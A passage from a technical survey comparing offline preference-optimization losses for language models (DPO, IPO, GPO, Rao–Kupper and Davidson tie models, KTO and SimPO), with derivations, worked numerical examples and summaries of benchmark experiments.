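Fisch and colleagues illustrate how training could move in that direction with a bag-of-words policy, which gives each word one probability regardless of position. If the vocabulary has four equally likely words and "good clear answer" is preferred to "bad clear answer", DPO raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. The probability of the preferred response starts at 1.6%, rises to 2.1% when the scores are +1 and −1, and falls to 0.2% when they are +3 and −3. At those last scores, "good good good" has a probability of 75%. Real language models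 take account of word order, so this example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how they will behave.

Disjoint pairs guarantee the divergence, but it can also occur when pairs share responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy over three responses with one label per pair, in which A was preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. DPO converged to always giving A at every regularization strength they tried. With τ = 1, the IPO loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of about 45%, 32% and 23%. If the last label is reversed, so that the preferences form a cycle, the three DPO margins must add up to zero, and the DPO loss is lowest when all three are zero.

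In principle, rewards in two-stage RLHF can also become infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits, which keeps its scores finite and the policy closer to the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also describes the reward model as a source of regularization that DPO removes. Stopping DPO early keeps the margins finite too, but then the length of training determines how far the policy moves from the reference model.

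### What IPO fixes and what it gives up

IPO keeps the KL penalty effective when labels are unanimous, which was its main purpose. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adopts it partly for this reason and partly because it can model non-transitive preferences. The second reason holds only in part. IPO's objective is well defined when preferences form a cycle, but its solution gives each response a single score, the win rate, and ranking responses by a single score cannot produce a cycle.

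IPO and DPO put the log-ratios in the same order, given unlimited pairs drawn independently from μ, an unrestricted policy class and a finite DPO solution. At the minimum of the DPO loss, each response's predicted win rate against μ equals its actual win rate, and a higher implicit reward always means a higher predicted win rate. Dropping the Bradley–Terry model therefore changes only the distances between the log-ratios.

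This conflicts with one of the experiments by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. They constructed partly cyclical preferences among four responses, in which the first beats the second 99% of the time and the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. They report that at τ = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth response, while DPO chose the first because of the 99% preference. But if all pairs are equally common, the average win rates are 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the fourth response a reward about 0.8 above the first. With unlimited data, DPO should therefore choose the fourth response too. The reported difference probably came from the sampling or the optimization.

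A more practical way to handle cycles is to change μ during training. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 result that minimizing the IPO loss on pairs from the current policy amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. On average, no opponent beats a policy at such an equilibrium. This version is no longer offline, because its pairs come from the policy being trained.

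The drawback of a finite target is that every labelled pair gets the same one, 1/(2τ), whether the preferred answer is barely better or clearly better. If the margin for a clearly better answer exceeds the target, the squared loss pushes the margin back down.

IPO's target is also relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a model trained with IPO ranks a pair correctly only if 1/(2τ) exceeds any initial bias towards the wrong response. In the capital-city example, the reference model gives "Canberra" 2% and "Sydney" 8%, a log-probability difference of −1.386. Even with unanimous raters, the trained model favours "Canberra" only if τ is below 0.36. If three in four raters choose "Canberra", τ must be below 0.18.

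IPO also does not keep each response near its reference probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not either probability itself. DPO leaves likelihoods underdetermined in the same way. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge this underdetermination in an appendix, with an example where infinitely many policies have the same minimal loss because a third response never appears in the data.

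Fisch and colleagues raise another objection. Suppose the dataset has one label saying that B beats A and one saying that C beats B. IPO separates the log-ratios of C and A by 1/τ. Adding a label that C beats A should increase confidence in C, but the gap shrinks to 2/(3τ). The IPO objective prescribes this smaller gap, because when all three pairs are equally common, the win rates of C and A are 5/6 and 1/6, which differ by 2/3. The larger gap comes from a dataset without the third pair, which breaks the assumption in step 5. The objection is therefore more about using IPO's loss on incomplete comparisons, as people do in practice, than about its objective.

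The same group tested IPO on Reddit summaries. They built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% across the sets, and scored the trained models with the reward model that had supplied the labels. When longer summaries won half the time or less, both DPO and IPO did significantly worse than reward distillation, which has a squared loss like IPO's but sets the target for each pair to the difference between two scores from a reward model. A finite target evidently did not make IPO robust to this bias, and graded targets did better. The experiment covers one task and one small model, PaLM-2-XS.

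### Choosing a convex loss

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO) starts from reward modelling and treats it as binary classification. A classifier has to predict which response won, and the difference between two rewards is its prediction. Statisticians have many loss functions f for this task. Replacing the reward difference with the margin gives a preference loss for each of them,

E[f(βh(y_w, y_l))].

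The paper requires f to slope downwards at zero, so that the first step of training favours the preferred response. It also extends DPO's equivalence with two-stage RLHF to every such f.

IPO's loss can therefore be derived with the steps in either order. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues apply optimality first, with the win rate as the reward, and get a squared loss. GPO first fits the reward model with a squared loss, for which the best-fitting reward is proportional to the win rate plus a constant, and then applies optimality.

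In the table, x is βh. The last two columns give the gap h that minimizes the average loss on a pair of responses when raters prefer the first with probability 0.9 and when they all prefer it.

| f(x) | Method | Effect on a large margin | Gap at 0.9 | Gap at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + exp(−x)) | DPO | Weak push upwards | 2.197/β | infinite |
| Squared, (x − 1)² | IPO, with β = 2τ | Push back to the target | 0.8/β | 1/β |
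| Hinge, max(0, 1 − x) | SLiC | None | 1/β | 1/β or more |
| Truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − x)² | New | None | 0.8/β | 1/β or more |
| Exponential, exp(−x) | New | Weak push upwards | 1.099/β | infinite |
| Savage, 1/(1 + exp(x))² | New | Weak push upwards | 2.197/β | infinite |

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) also has a supervised term, which the table leaves out. SLiC's hinge loss is the least sensitive to how many raters agree, because any majority short of unanimity gives the same gap of 1/β. The slope of the Savage loss flattens again for badly misranked pairs, so the loss is not convex, although the paper lists it with the convex ones.

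Near the start of training, all the smooth losses resemble IPO. Expanding f around zero gives a linear term, which rewards a larger margin, and a quadratic term, which penalizes distance from the reference model. The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| determines the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. This ratio is 1 for IPO's squared loss and 1/2 for DPO's logistic loss, so early in training DPO with a given β behaves like IPO with half that β.

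This quadratic penalty differs from the KL divergence that the derivation started from. The penalty is averaged over responses in the dataset, whereas the gradient of the KL divergence averages a similar penalty over the policy's own responses. In a summarization experiment, the two rose together while the policy stayed close to the reference model, the quadratic penalty from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. With a small β, they were much more weakly related.

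The GPO experiments suggest that the choice of f matters less than the choice of β. An 11-billion-parameter preference model judged summaries from policies trained with each of the six losses. All the losses reached a similar peak quality at a similar KL divergence, and quality fell as the divergence grew further. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best with β at about 1, and most of the others with β at about 10. Comparing the losses at a single β would therefore mostly show the effect of different regularization strengths.

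### DPO Unchained

GPO changes the loss but keeps the KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues let the penalty, the choice model and the loss vary independently.

For the optimality step, they allow any Bregman divergence, a family of measures of difference that includes KL. They reach this family by requiring that a policy trained in one round be the best starting point for the next, whatever the new rewards are. They also prove that, with more than two responses, KL is essentially the only Bregman divergence that comes from a loss in which each response's term depends on its own probability alone.

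The choice model has the form p(y ≻ y′) = F(u(y) − u(y′)), where u is a utility and F is strictly increasing. If z = u(y) − u(y′), the two choice probabilities are F(z) and F(−z). They can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the rater abstains. The motivating cases are comparisons between very different things, such as two potential keynote speakers with unrelated strengths. Zhou and colleagues derive this form from axioms about choices between lotteries, in which chance decides which of two responses the rater sees.

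Their main theorem connects the choice model to the training loss through strictly proper losses. A loss on predicted probabilities is strictly proper if predicting the true probability, and only that, minimizes its average. The theorem covers any strictly increasing training loss ψ, applied to minus the margin, and any strictly increasing curve F̃ from margins to probabilities. For every such combination, there is a strictly proper loss (ℓ₀, ℓ₁) with

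ψ(z) = ℓ₀(F̃(z)).

The proof constructs the loss from two penalties. Applying the inverse of F̃ and then ψ gives ℓ₀, the penalty when the event does not happen. The penalty when it does happen, ℓ₁, must then have slope −((1 − q)/q)ℓ₀′(q) at each prediction q. If the true probability is p, the average loss has slope ℓ₀′(q)(q − p)/q, which is negative below p and positive above it, so the average loss is lowest at q = p. The argument requires ψ to be increasing but not necessarily convex. This requirement excludes IPO, because its squared loss rises again once the margin passes the target.

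Zhou and colleagues conclude that designers of preference losses can forget about the choice model, since any suitable ψ is compatible with any suitable F. This is true of compatibility but not of what training recovers. The theorem uses ψ for one of the two possible labels and ℓ₁ for the other, while the training loss uses ψ for both. The margin m that minimizes the training loss satisfies

p/(1 − p) = ψ′(m)/ψ′(−m),

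and F does not appear in this equation. If 90% of Bradley–Terry raters prefer the first response, the true utility gap is 2.197, but the exponential loss settles at 1.099. The ranking is right and the distance is wrong. The utilities come out correctly only when ℓ₁ is the mirror image of ℓ₀ under the chosen F, as it is for the log-loss with the sigmoid. Savage's loss is another such case, and it shows that a non-convex loss can recover Bradley–Terry rewards exactly.

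The paper has one small experiment, with Gemma-2-2B on AlpacaEval 2. Models trained with three versions of a non-convex loss won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons against models trained with the exponential loss, averaged over two runs. The results show that training with a non-convex loss is feasible but are too few to establish an advantage.

### Choice models with ties

Raters often find two responses equally good. DPO has no label for ties, and developers usually discard such pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that include a tie as a third outcome. The optimality step stays the same, and only the function applied to the margin d changes.

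The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that raters cannot perceive small differences. A response wins only if it seems better by more than a threshold α:

p(win) = σ(d − α), p(tie) = (exp(2α) − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α).

The Davidson model, from 1970, keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as in Bradley–Terry and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

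p(win) = 1/(1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2)), p(tie) = 2ν exp(−d/2) p(win).

Chen and colleagues set α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. The table shows the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss.

| Margin | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 |
| 2.197 | 0.90 / 0 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.56 / 0.38 / 0.06 |

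The loss for each pair is the negative log probability of its label. For a tie, the loss under both models is lowest at a margin of zero, so training pulls the two responses' log-ratios together. For a win, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as in DPO, so modelling ties does not solve the one-label problem for pairs with a clear winner.

Ties also differ from the abstentions in Zhou and colleagues' framework. Under one of their axioms, a rater shown two copies of the same response must pick one rather than abstain. In the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, two identical responses have the highest possible probability of a tie.

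Chen and colleagues tested the two losses on translation and summarization. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarization, they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Reddit posts and counted the pair with the smallest margin for each post as a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the data.

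Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response as the winner, lowered quality on all three test sets at nearly every level of KL divergence. It also kept the policy closer to the reference model. Chen and colleagues relate this to DPO's ideal solution, in which the log-ratio gap is zero when raters are evenly split. When they labelled the same pairs as ties and used the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss, the policy again stayed closer to the reference model but quality did not drop, so the benefit was mainly stronger regularization. The ties came from automatic scores, so the results may not carry over to ties that people declare.

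Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, independently derive a loss of the Rao–Kupper form. They found ties in UltraFeedback. For example, two nearly identical answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, but one was labeled "preferred". They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs, 0% to 30% of them ties, with the tie threshold α set to 0.5, at which equally good responses tie about a quarter of the time. Models trained with their loss predicted preferences more accurately than models trained with DPO, both on similar data and on a separate benchmark.

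Their loss also beat DPO when the training data contained no ties, so information from ties cannot explain that result. Without ties, the loss differs from DPO only in the constant α inside the sigmoid, which has the same form as the target margin in SimPO.

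## KTO: learning from single judgements instead of pairs

All the losses so far need two responses to the same prompt, but chatbot users usually see one answer and click thumbs up or thumbs down. KTO learns from such labels, which mark a single response as desirable or undesirable.

The Bradley–Terry model is a model of comparisons, so it does not apply to single labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues replace it with a value function, which describes how much a person likes one outcome.

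### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people don't simply maximize their expected gain when outcomes are uncertain. In this theory, people judge an outcome z against a reference point z_0, such as their current wealth, and losses affect them more than gains. From experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that the median person values a gain at (z − z_0)^0.88 and a loss at −2.25(z_0 − z)^0.88. A loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and each additional dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before.

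Prospect theory also has a weighting function that describes how people misjudge probabilities. KTO omits it because raters never see the model's full distribution. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) later added distorted probabilities to KTO, DPO and other losses, and reports that the modified losses can match online training when using offline data.

### Building the loss

The reward is the log-ratio h, by definition, with DPO's optimality step as additional support.

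The reference point z_0 comes from the assumption that raters judge a response against everything the policy might write for the same prompt. It is therefore the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses, which is the KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref).

KTO uses a sigmoid as its value function because the exponent 0.88 made training numerically unstable. The sigmoid keeps the S-shape, which is steepest at the reference point and flatter on both sides. The constant β determines how quickly it flattens. In DPO, β comes from the KL penalty, but in KTO it describes the rater's attitude to risk.

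Two weights, λ_D for desirable and λ_U for undesirable responses, replace the factor 2.25. They follow the label, so a desirable response below the reference point still has the weight λ_D. Both are 1 by default, which leaves out loss aversion altogether. The loss on one example is

desirable: λ_D(1 − σ(β(h − z_0)))

undesirable: λ_U(1 − σ(β(z_0 − h))).

Factorization is used only when the code computes h token by token. The psychological evidence for the loss is weak because the experiments were about money, and Ethayarajh and colleagues think people almost certainly judge text differently.

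### A partition function with nothing to cancel

In DPO, log Z(x) drops out because both responses share a prompt. With one response it stays:

r(x, y) = βh*(x, y) + β log Z(x),

where h* is the log-ratio under the optimal policy π*. The same log-ratio can therefore correspond to a high reward for one prompt and a low reward for another.

Subtracting the expected reward solves this. Averaging both sides over responses from π* gives

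E_π*[r] = β KL(π*‖π_ref) + β log Z(x),

because the average of h* is the KL divergence and Z(x) is the same for every response. The difference between the two equations is

r(x, y) − E_π*[r] = β(h*(x, y) − KL(π*‖π_ref)).

The right-hand side is the quantity inside KTO's sigmoid, with π* in place of the policy being trained. In the earlier three-response example with β = 1, the third response has a reward of 2 and the average reward is 1.350. The difference is 0.650, which equals the log-ratio of 0.973 minus the KL divergence of 0.323.

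The KL divergence must be specific to that prompt. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives a similar identity by averaging over the policy that generated the data. Zhang points out that the mean reward and KL divergence in this identity cannot be obtained from a single response.

Even with an exact reference point, KTO does not recover π*. Write u for β(h − z_0), and suppose that a share q of raters mark a response as desirable. With both weights equal to one, the average loss is

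q + (1 − 2q)σ(u).

The loss keeps falling as u rises if q is above one half, and as u drops if q is below one half. A logistic loss, −log σ, would instead be lowest at σ(u) = q.

Suppose the approval rates in the example are the sigmoids of the centred rewards, which gives 21%, 41% and 66% for the three responses. The logistic loss then has its minimum at π*, where the third response has a probability of 53%. KTO instead keeps raising the probability of the third response and lowering the other two, towards a policy that always gives the third.

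### What the code computes

Calculating z_0 as defined would require sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and set the average to zero if it is negative. They use the result as z_0 for every example in the batch and do not backpropagate through it.

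The documentation for Hugging Face's KTO Trainer, a popular open-source implementation, recommends at least four examples per step because smaller batches give a poor estimate. The code also averages the estimate across devices.

The mismatch is deliberate because people often chose the original responses for being especially good or bad, so those responses have unusually large log-ratios. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that the estimate is biased and argue that a person's reference point would be biased too, towards recently rated outputs.

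These shortcuts break the exact cancellation. If the KL divergence is 1 for one prompt and 9 for another, a shared value of 5 makes an average response to the first prompt look 4 too low and an average response to the second look 4 too high. Some later papers, including *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies KTO to image generation, write the average over prompts into the definition.

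The average log-ratio equals the KL divergence only if the responses come from the policy. In the three-response example, responses drawn from the reference model would have an average log-ratio of −0.327. The code would raise this to zero, but the KL divergence is 0.323. Mismatched responses are usually even less like what the policy would write for the prompt than the reference model's responses are.

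Because KTO does not backpropagate through the KL term z_0, this term affects the size of an example's update but never its direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that a blunt increase in a desirable response's reward also raises z_0, so the model has to learn exactly what makes the response desirable. This describes the value of the loss, but the gradient does not penalize the blunt increase, because a larger z_0 only changes how heavily later examples are weighted.

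### Where the gradient fades

Each example raises the log-probability of its response if the response is desirable and lowers it if undesirable, in proportion to λβσ(u)(1 − σ(u)). The table assumes β = 0.1, z_0 = 5 and weights of one. Its last two columns omit the common factor β.

| Log-ratio h | Loss if desirable | Loss if undesirable | KTO gradient weight | Logistic weight if desirable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
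| −45 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −5 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 15 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 55 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A desirable response with a log-ratio of 15 is 10 above the reference point. Its loss is 0.269, and it still gets about four fifths of the maximum weight. An undesirable response with a log-ratio of 55 has nearly the highest possible loss because the policy has made it far more likely, but its weight is only 0.007, so training barely corrects it.

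Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as protection against noise, because an example that the policy gets badly wrong may be mislabeled. They also warn that KTO may ignore examples that are hard but correctly labeled, and they suggest countering this with a smaller β and more passes through the data.

### Contradictory labels

When raters disagree about a prompt's two possible responses, the optimal DPO policy favours the minority's choice if the reference model favours it strongly enough. In the capital-city example, three in four raters chose "Canberra", but the optimal DPO policy gave it odds of 3:4. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that every KTO update, by contrast, raises the odds of the majority's choice if λ_D = λ_U.

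The theorem compares the policy DPO converges to with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO's early updates also raise the odds of "Canberra", but they stop when the odds reach 3:4. KTO's updates have no such stopping point, so the probability of "Canberra" would eventually approach 1. The same would happen with a 51% majority, whatever the value of β. IPO was designed to avoid this loss of regularization. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

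They also say that KTO ignores intransitive preferences. In a balanced cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, each response is desirable half the time and KTO's average updates cancel. DPO also leaves the reference model unchanged in this case, so KTO has no advantage.

Another theorem in the KTO paper concerns two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Both rewards predict the same preferences but can give responses different values, so fitting preferences does not necessarily maximize the value people get. The proof keeps z_0 fixed. If z_0 is instead the expected reward, as the cancellation requires, it shifts by the same amount as the reward and the values stay the same.

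### Comparisons with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly tested KTO on preference pairs, splitting each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the responses used for supervised fine-tuning.

After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two did not differ significantly on Pythia. Llama models trained with DPO alone wrote much longer answers and sometimes invented whole conversations. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO did about as well without supervised fine-tuning as with it.

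To test KTO on unbalanced data, the researchers randomly removed desirable examples from the Llama-7B training set and raised λ_D to compensate. With 90% of the desirable examples removed and λ_D at 13.33, KTO still beat DPO. They also used KTO to train Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset with only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The win rate was 63.1%, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were nearly four points, so these differences are uncertain.

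Human judges saw a larger gap. They preferred KTO's answers to the fine-tuning responses in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, and DPO's in 62.1%.

A further experiment changed one part of KTO at a time while training Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one pass through UltraFeedback. BBH tests difficult reasoning, MMLU knowledge, HumanEval programming, and TydiQA question answering in several languages.

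| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO with z_0 = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 30.7 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with a logistic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

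The logistic version keeps the single labels and the reference point, but its scores are all within 2.5 points of DPO's. Most of KTO's advantage here, and its disadvantage on TydiQA, therefore seems to come from the S-shaped value function.

Removing the reference point z_0 lowers the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit a test of 200 problems. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the 4.0-point drop is weak evidence that z_0 helps on GSM8K.

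### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. They used a learning rate of 10^−6 for both methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 5 × 10^−6 for KTO and say that its best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's, so this comparison may understate KTO's performance.

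Jung and colleagues propose BCO, a logistic loss for single labels. It subtracts the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable responses instead of z_0. They prove that, for paired data, the sum of the two single-response losses is an upper bound on the DPO loss for any subtracted constant.

Another experiment took most desirable examples from chatbot conversations (ShareGPT) and most undesirable ones from a collection of standard language tasks (FLAN). When only a quarter of the data had both labels for the same prompt, training with KTO made the model worse on the FLAN tasks. BCO avoided this by giving more weight to undesirable examples whose prompts resembled those of the desirable ones. Without this weighting, BCO also made the model worse on those tasks, so KTO's reference point was not the only cause.

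The earlier balance experiment could not have revealed this problem, because removing desirable examples at random leaves the two groups with similar prompts. In real feedback, the two groups may have different prompts. If a chatbot is good at writing and bad at coding, most thumbs-down labels will be on coding prompts, so the labels will partly depend on the prompt.

### Other ways to handle the reference point

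Direct reward optimization (DRO) learns a second function alongside the policy, which gives each prompt its own value. At the optimum, this value equals β log Z(x). *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) introduced DRO to avoid assuming one value for a whole batch. DRO outperformed KTO on UltraFeedback with two sizes of the T5 model, though the paper describes its experiments as limited in tasks and scale.

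*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, simplifies the estimate. Diffusion language models refine a whole text in repeated passes, so calculating z_0 takes too much computation. The paper uses the average estimated log-ratio of the batch's own prompt–response pairs as the reference point, without clamping. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, this average is the midpoint that BCO uses.

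They prove that, among constants shared by a batch, this average minimizes the noise from estimating the log-ratios. The proof does not address differences between prompts. On two datasets, the trained model won 65.9% and 62.3% of comparisons with the original LLaDA-8B-Instruct, but these figures measure the whole method and don't isolate the effect of the new reference point.

*LaneRoPE* (2026), a method for coordinating several answers as a model writes them in parallel, drops z_0 from KTO to avoid the extra computation and because its models start out close to the one that generated the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues allow z_0 = 0 when supervised fine-tuning has already covered the desirable responses, but consider the estimate necessary otherwise.

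KTO remains in use for training agents. *Bathys* (2026) compares it with DPO for models that carry out long web searches, using the same pool of successful and failed attempts. KTO produced the stronger and more stable model, which then served as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

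## SimPO and other losses without a reference model

Unlike KTO, SimPO needs preference pairs but no reference model. Meng and colleagues chose its reward to match text generation instead of deriving it from an optimal policy. A later derivation accounts for only part of the loss.

### A reward chosen to match generation

SimPO's reward is βa, where a = log π(y|x)/|y| is the average log-probability per token and |y| is the number of tokens. The loss on one pair is

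−log σ(βa_w − βa_l − γ).

Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the dispreferred one has 100 tokens with an average of −0.6. The totals are −100 and −60, so a reward based on totals puts the preferred response 40 behind, and training would have to inflate the probability of long text to close the gap. With a reward based on averages, the preferred response is already 0.1 ahead. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the sigmoid's argument is 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8 and the loss is 1.17.

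Critics of DPO's reward object that it compares the policy with a reference model that plays no part in generation. The preferred response can therefore have a higher implicit reward than the rejected response but a lower probability. This happens to "Canberra" under the optimal DPO policy in the capital-city example. If each answer is a single token, SimPO with β = 1 and no target margin instead gives "Canberra" odds of 3:1, the same as the odds among the raters.

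Meng and colleagues found this disagreement in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly. In those pairs, the preferred response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) made a similar comparison on held-out pairs in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, using the probability of the whole response. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO at several values of β. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the implicit reward and the policy's own probabilities each favoured the preferred response. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, also as a percentage.

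| β | Implicit reward correct | Policy correct | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 14.0 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 12.4 |

The mismatch shrinks as β falls, as the theory predicts, because a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. But the model that ranked pairs most accurately did not produce the best answers. A second model, Tulu 2 7B, ranked 68% of pairs correctly at β = 0.005 but produced degenerate text. Better agreement between reward and likelihood is therefore not enough to explain SimPO's results.

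SimPO's reward also matches generation less closely than its motivation suggests. Beam search often ranks candidates by average log-probability, but Meng and colleagues evaluated their models by sampling on AlpacaEval 2 and by taking the most probable next token on Arena-Hard, and neither procedure compares complete answers by that average.

### What the target margin does

In SimPO, the preferred response's reward must exceed the other's by more than the constant γ for its modeled probability of winning to exceed one half. Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call such a constant a home advantage. The comparison is inexact, because a home advantage belongs to a side known before the match, so the two sides' chances of winning still add up to one. SimPO subtracts γ from whichever response won. With γ = 1.4, two responses with equal rewards would each win with probability σ(−1.4), about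 0.20, leaving a probability of about 0.60 that neither wins. In the Rao–Kupper model, this remainder is the probability of a tie.

The margin also increases the fitted reward differences. If three in four raters prefer one response, the average loss is lowest at a reward difference of 1.10 without a margin and 2.14 with γ = 1.4. When raters are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows past γ, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at its target difference.

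In the experiments, a larger γ steadily raised the share of held-out pairs that the reward ranked correctly. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell, while the preferred responses lost probability. The DPO runs with small β showed the same pattern, with ranking still improving after answer quality had peaked.

### Benchmark gains in 2024

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on two model families in two settings. In the "base" setting, they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves and used the responses already in UltraFeedback. In the "instruct" setting, they started from a released chat model and paired the responses from that model that PairRM ranked best and worst. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

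| Setting | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 8.4 / 1.3 | 15.1 / 10.4 | 21.5 / 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 17.1 / 12.6 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 6.2 / 3.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 22.0 / 23.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 26.0 / 22.3 | 40.3 / 32.6 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

SimPO led DPO in all eight comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, it also beat the best of eight other methods by 3.6 to 4.8 points in every setting. The standard deviations of the raw win rates were 1.0 to 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Tuning may explain part of it, because the search covered twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only three values of β for DPO, with four learning rates for each method.

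Dropping the reference model also saved about 20% of the training time and 10% of the peak memory per GPU. DPO can match the memory saving by running the reference model separately, before training.

Labelling the Llama-3 instruct data with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, narrowed the gap between DPO and SimPO in some respects. Both had a raw win rate of 47.5%, but SimPO's answers were shorter, so it led by 53.7% to 48.2% after length control. Gemma-2-9B reached 72.4% when trained with SimPO and 67.8% with DPO. SimPO training also raised the model from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

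With Llama-3, but not Gemma, these gains in conversation could come with losses in mathematics and knowledge. The released Llama-3 model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 78.5% to 57.4%, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 61.7% to 54.9%. Lowering the learning rate from 10^−6 to 4 × 10^−7 preserved both abilities but reduced the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 38.8%.

SimPO initially led among Llama-3-8B models, but a later variant outperformed it. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) keeps SimPO's reward and margin but replaces the logistic loss. This version scored 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 38.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 53.7% and 36.5% for SimPO on the same data.

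### Which part of SimPO brings the gain

Meng and colleagues removed the length normalization and the margin from SimPO one at a time, then added each to DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the Mistral models.

| Loss | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
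| DPO with length normalization | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

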